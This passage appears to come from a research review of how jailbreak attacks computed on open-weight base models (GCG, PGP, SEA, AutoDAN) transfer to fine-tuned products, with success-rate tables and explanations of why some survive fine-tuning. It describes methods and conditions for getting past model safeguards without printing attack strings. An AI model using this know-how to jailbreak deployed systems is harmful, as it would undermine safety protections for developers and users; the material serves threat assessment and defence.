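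Tan and colleagues' own attack does roughly this by searching for inputs that push the base's internal states in the direction v and in a direction associated with successful attacks on the base. When they gave v more influence over the search, the transfer success rate on one fine-tuned model rose from 56% to 66% and then levelled off. This is modest evidence that v matters, but it is not conclusive, because every new wording changes many things in the internal states at once.

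They also tried replacing the usual probe with other kinds, and the results are a good warning against trusting a probe's accuracy:

| Type of probe | Correct predictions | Transfer success rate of the attack it guided |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | 77.4% | 69% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 75.3% | 44% |
| Curved boundary (Nyström) | 82.7% | 3% |
| Curved boundary (RBF) | 80.5% | 2% |

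The two probes that predicted best were almost useless for guiding an attack, so an accurate probe had not necessarily found anything that an attacker could use. Tan and colleagues suspect that these curved probes distort the geometry of the internal states. The reason may also be that a curved boundary has no single direction for an attacker to follow.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in a model's internal states from one type of jailbreak and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different types. This suggests that many jailbreaks work through a common internal mechanism. If so, a product that inherits the mechanism from its base model could be vulnerable to several types at once. But the experiment didn't test whether the mechanism survives fine-tuning.

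Tan and colleagues hypothesize that safety training concentrates refusals in a limited part of the space of internal states, that ordinary fine-tuning leaves this part mostly intact, and that the inputs that transfer are those that push the internal state out of it. Two of their other results fit this hypothesis. When they attacked a programming model, stand-in models with no programming training guided the attack as well as a set that included some with that training, so the direction in which to push the internal state doesn't seem to depend on the product's task. The fine-tuned copies also still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without an attack. Pellworth would want to inherit those refusals, but if the hypothesis is right, it also inherits the ways around them.

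The fine-tuning in these experiments was light, a single pass through between 8,000 and 80,000 examples. Tan and colleagues varied the number of passes and the size of the training steps on only one model, where it made little difference. But Cursor gave Composer 2 far more training than any of these experiments used.

### Do models with similar internal states share attacks?

If shared internal structure explains transfer, two models with similar internal states should tend to fail on the same inputs, even without a common base. Angell and colleagues tested this with 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. They scored each pair of models on how similar their internal states were when processing harmless prompts. Jailbreaks carried over more often between models with higher similarity scores. They also did so more often if they had worked strongly on the first model, which matches the toy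 model's rule about margins.

A correlation like this has other possible explanations. Two models with similar internal states may also share training data or a developer, which could be why the same attacks work on both. Angell and colleagues therefore made pairs of models more alike by training one, the student, on the replies of the other, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in about 5,000 of the student's own refusals to stop the training from weakening its safeguards. The teacher never received a harmful request.

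In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, a large gain given that few pairs in the study scored above 0.5. In the other two, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student succeeded on the teacher more often than before.

This is better evidence of a cause than the probe's, because Angell and colleagues changed something and transfer changed with it. It still doesn't isolate internal similarity, since a student trained on a teacher's replies also learns to write like the teacher. The timing doesn't quite fit either, as similarity jumped early in the training and then stayed flat, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at only one layer, which is plausible, but some other effect of the training could be responsible.

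Angell and colleagues did not test a base model against products fine-tuned from it, so applying their result to Pellworth is an extrapolation, though it seems a safe one. Before fine-tuning, Pellworth's model is identical to the base, including all its internal states. Training then moves the two apart, whereas Angell and colleagues' students began far from their teachers and became only partly similar to them. Pellworth could measure how far its model has moved, because it has both sets of weights and the comparison needs only harmless prompts.

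### Overfitting to the base

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They argue that computed attacks often fail on other models because they overfit the model they come from, meaning that they succeed by exploiting fine details of its weights.

They delete one part of an input at a time and record how much the model's judgement of the writer's intent changes, which gives each part a share of the influence. In their worked example, the two words that reveal the harmful purpose have 58% of the influence on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. When GCG adds a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of the request, the suffix has 63% of the influence, the two words have 15%, and the model complies. On the chat version of Llama-2-13B, a larger model in the same series, the same suffix has only 35%,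 the two words have 26%, and the model refuses. An attack in ordinary prose, written by a second language model, also has less influence on the larger model (43%) than on the smaller one (67%).

Lin and colleagues also swapped the two halves of the suffix and tested it again on the smaller model. The suffix's share of the influence fell from 63% to 40%. They take this as a sign that the suffix relies on a precise interaction between its tokens and the model's weights. However, the swap shows only that the order of the tokens matters, and these figures come from a single request. Still, the claim that such suffixes are fragile fits Tan and colleagues' results, in which nearly half of the GCG inputs that worked on Llama-2-7B failed on its fine-tuned versions.

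The two accounts are compatible because Meta trained Llama-2-13B separately rather than fine-tuning it from Llama-2-7B. The two models have different numbers of layers, so their weights can't be matched to each other, and an input that exploits exact details of the smaller model has nothing equivalent to exploit in the larger one. A fine-tuned version of the smaller model starts from its exact weights, so it can inherit even a quirk that no other model has.

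The toy model behaves the same way. The input x′ is completely overfitted, in that the attacker chose every step from the signs of the base model's weights. It therefore fails on the unrelated model, but it works on the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning didn't change those signs. The narrower attack, (0, 1, 0.9), was also overfitted, and it failed on both models.

So overfitting reduces an attack's success much more against unrelated models than against the base's own descendants. This may also apply to different types of jailbreak. Angell and colleagues found that prompts that gave the model a persona carried over between models far more often than prompts in cipher, and they suggest that ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. A cipher that beats the base could therefore be a poor choice against most other products but a reasonable one against Pellworth's, though their experiments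 don't test this.

Trying to avoid overfitting to the base model may even make an attack less effective. Lin and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't use the fragile suffix, so that it could reach models whose weights are private. Tan and colleagues tested it on models fine-tuned from eight bases, and it did worse than plain GCG for six of the eight. This was partly because it often failed on the base models too. Even so, an attacker who knows the product's base doesn't need to avoid its quirks, and would do better to test on fine-tuned copies to find out which quirks survive fine-tuning.

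None of this yet lets anyone calculate in advance whether a given input will carry over. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* notes that the field still lacks a rigorous analysis of when and why transfer happens. It identifies three measurable properties that correlate with successful transfer, one of which concerns only the harmful request, without the suffix. The toy model suggests why the request itself could matter. A request that starts with a score of 5 instead of 3 would still score 1 after the attacker's three steps, and the base model would refuse it.

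## How often do attacks carry over in controlled tests?

Researchers who computed attacks on a base model and tried them on its fine-tuned versions have recorded success rates from 0% to 99%. The rate depends on the attack, which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed, and what the researchers counted as a success. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Tan and colleagues tested text attacks on language models, and Wang and colleagues tested image attacks on models that read both images and text.

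Both groups made their own derived models, so they knew which base each one came from. Both studied only jailbreaks, so their rates apply to a subscriber who wants Pellworth's assistant to answer a harmful request. They don't measure how often an instruction hidden in a claim letter would carry over.

### Forty fine-tuned language models

Tan and colleagues started with eight open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion weights that had already had chat and safety training. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets, with the same mix of general instructions, programming and school mathematics as in their probe experiments. The resulting 40 models stood in for private products. They then tried to make these models answer 100 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection. None of these requests had appeared in the probe experiments.

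The language model that judged the replies had instructions to count only replies that were clearly harmful and had some substance, and to ignore those that merely discussed the subject.

The study compares three attackers. The first has the product's weights and runs GCG, the standard search method, directly on the product. The second has only the base model's weights, runs GCG on the base model and hopes that the inputs carry over. The third also has only the base model's weights, but uses Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), which Tan and colleagues designed to find inputs that still work after fine-tuning. The table gives transfer success rates for the second and third attackers, who never query the product.

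| Base model | GCG run on the product itself | GCG run on the base | PGP run on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |
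| Average | 49.8% | 21.9% | 75.9% |

Each figure is an average over the five fine-tuned versions of that base. PGP had similar results on two other collections of harmful requests, succeeding 54–88% of the time on one and 69–93% on the other.

GCG loses more than half of its success, on average, when the attacker has to work from the base model, because many of its inputs fit one model's weights too closely to work on another's. Fine-tuning didn't make the models harder to attack. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on each model, its success rates on a base and on that base's fine-tuned versions differed by less than six percentage points in every case. Anyone who stole the weights of Pellworth's assistant would therefore find it about as easy to attack as its base.

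PGP does better from the base model than GCG does with the product's own weights, but someone who has those weights could choose a better method than GCG. AutoDAN, an older method, beat PGP for four of the eight bases when run directly on the fine-tuned models. It succeeded every time on the versions of DeepSeek-7B, but only 7% of the time on the versions of Llama-2-13B. When the attacker had to run AutoDAN on the base instead, its success on the DeepSeek versions fell to 79%. Keeping the weights private therefore reduced the success of a given method, though an attacker could more than make up for this by switching to a better one.

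### Why PGP does better than GCG

PGP could have a higher transfer success rate because it succeeds against the base model more often, or because a larger share of those successful inputs still work after fine-tuning. The published figures let readers separate these two effects.

On Llama-2-7B, 45% of GCG's inputs worked on the base model, and an average of 24.4% worked on both the base and a fine-tuned version. About 54% of the inputs that worked on the base therefore carried over (24.4 ÷ 45). For PGP, the figures are 87% and 69.6%, so 80% carried over. If PGP's inputs had carried over only as often as GCG's, its transfer success rate (the share of inputs that work on both models) would have been about 47% (0.54 × 87%) instead of 69.6%. About half of PGP's 45-point advantage in transfer success on this model therefore comes from working on the base more often, and the rest from carrying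 over more often. Across all eight base models, 36% to 56% of GCG's successful inputs carried over, compared with 67% to 89% of PGP's.

PGP's inputs may survive better because they beat the base by a wide margin, which makes any input more likely to survive, as in the three-weight model. The direction that PGP takes from its probes may not be the cause. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues would have needed to run PGP with that direction switched off, but even the weakest setting in their reported comparison gave it some influence.

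The nearest substitute for PGP is SCAV, an older attack that also uses the base model's internal states to guide its search but isn't designed to find inputs that transfer. SCAV's inputs carried over 26–76% of the time, depending on the base model. This is lower than PGP's rate for every base model but much higher than GCG's. An attacker who doesn't know about PGP is therefore not limited to GCG's rates of 9–40%.

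PGP was also faster than GCG, taking about three minutes per input on Llama-2-7B compared with GCG's ten. This excludes the time the attacker needs to fine-tune or download copies of the base model to use as stand-ins for the product.

### How much did the attacker know?

The main tests used unusually good stand-ins. When Tan and colleagues used PGP to attack one fine-tuned version of a base model, the stand-ins were the other four versions of that base, which they had trained in the same way. For every target except the mathematics model, one of the four had also learned a similar kind of task. Pellworth's attacker would have to guess how Pellworth trained its model.

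Several smaller tests, all on versions of Llama-2-7B, suggest that this advantage didn't matter much. Against a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PGP succeeded 59% of the time with one stand-in, 67% with three and 69% with all four. The rate was 73% when the target had learned from the same data in a different prompt format. The earlier result on programming models also suggests that the stand-ins don't need to share the product's task. But the stand-ins and targets in all of these tests were fairly lightly trained. An attacker who uses lightly trained stand-ins against a heavily retrained product might do much worse.

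Tan and colleagues also chose PGP's settings using one of the 40 targets. PGP did no better on that target than on related targets, so the choice probably had little effect on the averages.

A real subscriber would have one advantage that these attackers lacked, since subscribers can try things on the product. Tan and colleagues tested this too, by letting PGP learn from the target's replies:

| Attacker's access | Transfer success rate on versions of Llama-2-7B |
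|---|---|
| Queries to the product, no use of the base's weights (PAIR and TAP) | 0–5% |
| The base's weights, no queries (PGP) | 66–78% |
| Both (PGP) | 75–85% |

Queries added about ten points on average, which supports the earlier suspicion that tests without them understate what a subscriber could do. In this table, the weights matter far more than the queries, but Llama-2-7B exaggerates the gap because it is unusually resistant to PAIR, a method that needs only queries. PAIR succeeded against the Llama-2-7B base with 4% of its inputs and against the DeepSeek-7B base with 47%. If Pellworth had built on a base like DeepSeek-7B, a subscriber could do considerable damage without downloading the base.

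Attacks also carried over at moderate rates between two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. This could matter if Pellworth had started from a model no longer available for download, because an attacker could instead develop attacks on another company's public fine-tune of that model.

### What the judge counted as harmful

The language model that judged the replies could make mistakes, so Tan and colleagues had two people read 50 replies it had marked as successful jailbreaks. The readers found specific, usable harmful content in 37 of them. The other 13 were intelligible and engaged with the request, but they were vague or incomplete, or they buried the content in role-play.

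All 50 replies came from one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, on which PGP had a success rate of 69%. If 74% of those successes contained something usable, about 51% of the original inputs produced a reply that would help a criminal. Because the sample is small, the true share of usable replies could easily be anywhere from 60% to 85%. Stricter scoring would probably lower the other rates too, though the readers didn't check replies from any other model.

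### Adapters, preference training and lower precision

All the results so far are for full fine-tuning. Companies often do something else, and they may also modify the model after training it. Tan and colleagues made several variants of the model fine-tuned on one of the general instruction datasets, did this for each of the eight bases, and attacked all of them with PGP:

| Variant | Lowest and highest rate among the eight bases | Average |
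|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 16 bits | 62–83% | 75% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 66–85% | 77% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 54–76% | 67% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 62–86% | 76% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 57–82% | 74% |
| Watermark added to the output | 64–85% | 76% |

The rate for a single base model comes from 100 inputs, so chance alone could move it by about nine percentage points in either direction. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

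Attacks carried over only slightly more often to models trained with LoRA than to fully fine-tuned ones, even though LoRA trained adapters containing 0.06% as many numbers as the whole model. The most likely reason is that the full fine-tuning was light too, so both kinds of training left the base model's weaknesses mostly intact. If Pellworth trains on a few thousand letters, full fine-tuning is unlikely to protect it much more than LoRA would.

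Preference training lowered the transfer success rate for all eight base models, by 5 to 13 points. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, a second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A drop in all eight would be unlikely if preference training had no effect, but more than half of the inputs still carried over. The training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which is common practice, so these results don't show what a longer or less restrained run would do.

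Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, raised or lowered the rates by at most six points. It is therefore unlikely to stop this kind of attack on the compressed copies that some hosting companies run. The watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its model's output, didn't stop the attack either.

### Is it really inheritance?

The PGP results show that an attacker who has a product's base model can often attack the product successfully. They are weaker evidence that the product inherited its weakness from that base model, because PGP also works when the attacker has the wrong base model.

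Tan and colleagues ran PGP on each of the eight base models and tried the resulting inputs on models fine-tuned from the other seven. Many of these mismatched pairs had transfer success rates above 60%. Inputs computed on the target's own base usually worked best, but those computed on Qwen-7B succeeded more often against a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek-7B than against one fine-tuned from Qwen-7B.

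Suppose an attacker succeeds 76% of the time with attacks developed on the base model Pellworth used, and 60% of the time with attacks developed on a different one. Knowing which base Pellworth used then raises the attacker's success rate by 16 percentage points. The other 60 points come from weaknesses that many models share, and Pellworth's model might have had them even if the company had trained it from scratch.

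GCG gives cleaner evidence, as its inputs carried over significantly better from a model's own base than from an unrelated one. The difference was especially large for a GCG variant that computes each input on two models at once, here Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. These inputs worked in 40% of attempts against fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, compared with 1% to 22% against fine-tuned versions of the other seven bases. The rate was lowest for Llama-2-13B, despite the shared name.

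The study's highest success rates come from PGP, which usually succeeds, partly because it finds inputs that work on many kinds of models. The best evidence of inheritance comes from GCG, which depends heavily on shared ancestry but fails most of the time.

### Images computed on Qwen2-VL

Wang and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that processes images and text, in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. They used the public model to compute images, then gave these to fine-tuned versions along with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. One image had to work for all the requests, whereas Tan and colleagues computed a new input for each.

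They fine-tuned the models on two datasets. One has 205,000 general questions about images, each with a detailed answer. The other has 3,927 examples that teach the model to reason about safety before replying. The safety dataset makes the test harder for the attacker and more informative, since the model is less likely to comply just because fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

They also varied which parts of the model they trained. They always trained the language part, but in some cases left the image encoder, the projector or both unchanged from the base model.

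Their method, Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA), combines a line of text with an image designed to keep working after the encoder's weights change. Wang and colleagues compared it with the line of text alone and with "ordinary" attack images, which they computed on the base model without allowing for fine-tuning. The table gives a range for the ordinary images because they made four kinds, each with a different limit on how far the pixels could change. All the fine-tuned models in the table had the safety training.

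| Parts that changed | Text alone, 2B | Ordinary images, 2B | SEA, 2B | Text alone, 7B | Ordinary images, 7B | SEA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base) | 90% | 80–95% | 99.7% | 15% | 85–99% | 99.7% |
| Language part | 8% | 27–52% | 98.9% | 2% | 41–71% | 93.1% |
| Language part and projector | 9% | 24–47% | 99.2% | 2% | 43–65% | 92.6% |
| Language part and image encoder | 5% | 0% | 96.7% | 2% | 0% | 89.2% |
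| Everything | 6% | 0% | 96.4% | 2% | 0% | 86.5% |

When the image encoder stayed frozen, ordinary images worked on between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the requests, even though the language part had just had safety training. Changing the projector made little difference. Wang and colleagues summarise the ordinary images as rarely transferring, but that is true only where the encoder changed. If Pellworth fine-tunes the language part of an image-reading model and leaves the encoder unchanged, an attacker may not need SEA.

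SEA's own success rates barely depend on which parts of the model changed. The lowest, 86.5%, is for the larger model after safety training of all its parts. The 520 test requests and the 50 that Wang and colleagues used to compute the image both came from AdvBench, so they may overlap. But even if all 50 were in the test set and succeeded, the lowest rate would still be about 85% on the other 470.

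SEA put no limit on how strange its image could look. This doesn't matter to a subscriber attempting a jailbreak, because nobody else needs to see the image. But a claimant who sent such an image to an insurer would be relying on no employee looking at it.

### Counting set phrases

These tests count a reply as a success if it contains a set phrase of agreement and no refusal words. SEA's line of text tells the model to begin its reply with that phrase. The ordinary images came without this text, so part of SEA's lead may come from this instruction.

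The text alone worked on only 2% of requests on the fully safety-trained 7B model, so the request for the phrase can't explain the whole result. Wang and colleagues also tested SEA with each of its two halves removed. Without the allowance for changes in the encoder, it succeeded on 1.9% of requests, so an ordinary image added nothing to the text. Without the text, it succeeded on 17.7%, compared with 86.5% when both halves were used. By this measure, an attacker who couldn't control the text beside the image should expect a success rate closer to 18%.

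Counting phrases can also hide attacks that work. On the 7B model whose language part had the general training, ordinary images succeeded on only 4–35% of requests by phrase count, but the model failed to refuse 76–91% of requests. It was answering without using the phrase, perhaps because 205,000 new examples had changed how it usually opens a reply. The phrase count makes this model look safer against ordinary images than the safety-trained one in the table, though it is probably less safe.

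The better evidence that SEA's images carry over comes from a test that didn't use the line of text or the phrase count. Wang and colleagues gave the fully safety-trained 7B model 1,225 openings of passages that tend to attract abusive continuations, and two automatic classifiers scored the results. One classifier found something toxic in 15% of the continuations with no attack and in 58% with SEA's image. The other found it in 5% and 49%. Ordinary images slightly lowered both figures. So an image computed on the public base can strongly affect a product even after safety training has changed every part of the model. Most of the increase, though, was in profanity and general toxicity, which may be easier to get from a model than usable instructions for a crime. Threats appeared in no more than about 3% of continuations.

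The approach did less well when Tan and colleagues adapted it to text. Attacks that combined it with GCG carried over 13–40% of the time, compared with 9–40% for GCG alone. This was not a full test of the idea, because they added random changes only to the model's last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the whole image encoder.

### What the models did without an attack

The models that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned refused almost every harmful request made without an attack, so the attacks account for nearly all of the harmful responses counted in their tables.

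The general training in the other study weakened refusals much more. The 7B base failed to refuse 0.4% of the plain requests. After general training of the language part alone, it failed to refuse 45%. SEA raised this to 99%, so the attack itself accounts for about 54 points. Not all of the 45% were harmful answers, because a vague or useless reply also counts if it contains no refusal words. Wang and colleagues report this check for only one fine-tuned model, and they don't report how often the safety-trained models comply with plain requests.

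Harmless-looking training data can leave refusals almost intact or remove nearly half of them. Pellworth can find out how much its own training weakened the assistant's refusals by sending the assistant plain harmful requests. If the assistant answers many of them, the subscriber has little need for a transfer attack.

### Larger models and heavier training

The models in both studies are small by current standards, and most came out in 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues did include two larger models with 70 billion weights each, which they fine-tuned with LoRA because full fine-tuning would have cost too much. PGP's average success rate was 59% for Llama-2-70B and 55% for Llama-3-70B, compared with 70% for Llama-2-7B and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

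LoRA probably doesn't explain the lower rates, since it slightly helped the attacker on the smaller models. PGP may have beaten the 70B bases less often, or its inputs may have survived fine-tuning less often. Tan and colleagues don't report how often it beat those bases, so we can't tell which happened. The rates also don't fall steadily as models get larger. A 3-billion-weight Llama model had rates of 58–66%, lower than those of the 8-billion-weight one.

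Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning to make them write out long chains of working before they answer, which gives the models more chances to detect a harmful request. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on difficult reasoning puzzles, and PGP still succeeded 65% of the time. But a 2023 model trained on puzzles is not a modern reasoning model, so this result is weak evidence of how well PGP would work against one.

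Very large open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 tend to be mixture-of-experts models. Fei and colleagues argue that inputs aimed at the router of such a model should carry over better than GCG's, because the router is much simpler than the full model.

Work on other kinds of data gives some idea of what heavier training does. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public model for a language that it handles poorly. They added nearly inaudible noise to recordings, computed it on the public model and played the results to fine-tuned versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They measured the word error rate:

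word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Across four base models, the average transcription error rate rose from 16% to 93%, which makes a transcript useless. Nafez and colleagues report that the attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. They never queried the fine-tuned models, so they had no more access than attackers who used PGP without queries. But their goal was easier to reach than a jailbreak's, because any mistake in the transcript counted, while a jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of answer.

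*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify recordings of brain activity. Some of the targets kept the public encoder frozen and trained only a new final layer, while others changed the encoder too. Under attack, average accuracy was 22–35% for the models with a frozen encoder and 43–55% for the others, depending on how far the attacker could alter the recording. Some of this gap may have existed before the attack. But the pattern matches the results for ordinary images on Qwen2-VL, where attacks also carried over best when fine-tuning had left the public encoder unchanged.

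None of these experiments comes close to Composer 2 in model size or amount of retraining. Cursor has the weights of both Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, so it could run the experiment itself by computing a few hundred attacks on Kimi K2.5 and counting how many work on Composer 2.

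## Do attacks carry over between models with no common base?

An attacker who guesses Pellworth's base model wrongly will compute attacks on a model that shares no weights with the assistant. Some of those attacks will still work. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how many do, and we need to know that to judge how much a common base helps an attacker.

### Five closed models in 2023

GCG comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that text computed on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They wanted each suffix to be universal, meaning that it would work when added to almost any harmful request. They computed two suffixes on Vicuna, an open chat model, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. Joining the three made a fourth. They then added the suffixes to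 388 harmful requests that had played no part in the search and sent them to closed models from three companies:

| Closed model | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
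| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets four tries at each request. For PaLM 2 the attacker gets up to 32, because Zou and colleagues collected eight replies to each input and counted it as a success if any of them was harmful.

These rates are history. Zou and colleagues showed their results to the companies before publishing and expected the examples to stop working.

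Separately trained models can share weaknesses for several reasons. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the inputs that fool a model fill a region of about 25 dimensions, and that the regions of two models overlap considerably. They also found cases in which attacks don't transfer at all. Text attacks may transfer for a simpler reason, which is that any model that understands English might follow a readable instruction, whatever its weights. Most of each suffix looked like nonsense, but Zou and colleagues noticed that one contained a readable instruction about how to begin the reply.

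Zou and colleagues also suggested that Vicuna was related in a way to OpenAI's models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can make the two behave alike even if they share no weights. This would help explain why the Vicuna suffixes worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude.

### Thirteen open models

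In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested and rejected the claim that attacks transfer reliably between models. They ran GCG three times on each of the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that had worked best in 2023, and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used a model trained to detect harmful text to classify the replies. For each model tested, they then subtracted the share of requests answered harmfully without a suffix from the share answered harmfully with one.

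Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference training for safety. On all six, the suffixes added almost nothing on average. They did better on only some of the other models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. Koala, Vicuna and Guanaco all started from Meta's LLaMA models, so their shared base may explain some of this success. Two other attack methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

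Meade and colleagues tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they used to compute them, which made the attack easier. But each suffix had to work for all 25 requests, which is harder than computing a new input for each one, as Tan and colleagues did. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues computed directly on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, so there was very little success to carry over to other models. Tan and colleagues' method usually worked against fine-tuned versions of the same model, so a model that resists universal suffixes can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

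Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to defeat. Meade and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and trained it on replies written by the safety-trained version. This student model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as its teacher. But suffixes from early in the GCG search, which did not yet affect the teacher, raised the student's rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points.

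The one controlled comparison did not find that preference training makes models more robust. Meade and colleagues trained the same small model twice on the same data, once by imitation and once by preference training, and both versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small to show a difference. The companies behind several of the robust models had also paid people to look for weaknesses before release, which may matter as much as the type of training.

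### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the dispute arises because the groups tested different models. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the original settings and way of counting successes. They got similar success rates on Vicuna, MPT-7B-Chat and the smaller Guanaco. They also tried Llama-2-7B, and the suffixes didn't work on it at all.

The repeat also helps with the objection that overfitting may have lowered the success rates in Meade and colleagues' main tests. Zou and colleagues had noticed that success on closed models rose during the first half of the GCG search and then began to fall, as the suffix overfitted the models used to create it. Meade and colleagues' main tests ran the search for more than three times as many steps on average. The repeat used the shorter search, and the suffixes still failed on Llama-2-7B.

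The groups also summarise their results differently. For their highest figures, Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if any suffix works, while Meade and colleagues average over suffixes. Pellworth's subscriber can try every suffix, so the any-suffix figures describe that threat better. An attacker who gets only one attempt should expect a success rate closer to the average.

Measured transfer rates also depend on how a study judges whether an attack succeeded. Meade and colleagues say that the 2023 study relied on matching set phrases, although Zou and colleagues describe counting reasonable attempts to comply, with human judgement where needed. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges tend to overestimate transfer. A weak judge can inflate the rates on every model, but it can't explain why the same suffixes work on one model and fail on another under the same judge.

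An attack's success rate on a closed product describes the whole service on the day of the test, because companies can change the model without telling anyone and outsiders can't see what surrounds it. Meade and colleagues still got suffixes to work on GPT-3.5 but had little success on GPT-4. OpenAI may have patched GPT-4 against this kind of text, or GPT-4 may be harder to attack. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter on Claude's chat site was stopping some requests before they reached the model.

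### Images rarely carry over

Attack images carried over even less often than attack text did. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) worked with more than 40 open models that read images and text. They computed attack images against 30 different models, one model at a time. Every image defeated the model it was computed on, but none had a noticeable effect on any other model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model.

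The researchers then computed images to attack eight models at once, which often helps attacks transfer. Each image worked against all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

The attack carried over only between very similar models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models that had started from identical parts, including the projector, and had been trained on overlapping data. They computed an attack image on one model and tried it on the other three. On a scale of how harmful and useful the replies were, the other three models' scores rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60% with it. The directly attacked model scored about 87.5%.

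Another experiment is relevant to products that have been heavily retrained. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an attack image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. By the time the model had gone through the data three times, the image had lost more than four fifths of its effect and raised the model's score to only about 40%, compared with about 30% for no attack.

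This result shouldn't reassure Pellworth too much, because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't design that image to survive further training. When they computed images on eight close relatives of a target model, the images usually worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack. They failed on one target, whose developers had first trained the projector separately. Wang and colleagues designed their images to allow for changes in the encoder, and those images also survived further training.

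### Text works on the same models

The images can't have failed because these models are robust to attacks in general, since text attacks do carry over between them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tested 16 models from Schaeffer and colleagues' main collection. It describes computing GCG suffixes on two of the models at a time and trying them on the other 14, without any image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and tended to be higher when the source and target shared a language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

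Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that image attacks fail to transfer because images give the attacker too much freedom. A short suffix can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, while one of their images could take about 10 to the power of two million, so the search can easily find an image that suits one model and no other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* instead attributes the failure to the projector, which differs from model to model. Its experiments tested this by skipping the projector and directly changing the numbers that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer, though they too had enormous freedom, so freedom can't be the whole explanation.

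The same work contains the clearest comparison of related and unrelated models. Its attacks on internal states failed between separately developed models but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model. These versions were made by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving copies along the way. On a scale where 1 means that two models' internal states point in the same direction, every pair of fine-tuned versions scored above 0.9, while the unrelated pairs scored below 0.05. A common base can therefore determine whether attacks of this kind transfer at all.

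### A better search in 2025

Low transfer rates for GCG may say more about GCG than about the models. GCG looks for text that makes one exact opening sentence likely, yet models differ in how they would word and format such a sentence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, loosened this requirement. They computed universal attacks on Llama-3-8B and tried them on seven other models with 200 harmful requests:

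| Target | GCG | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average | 18.4% | 50.3% |

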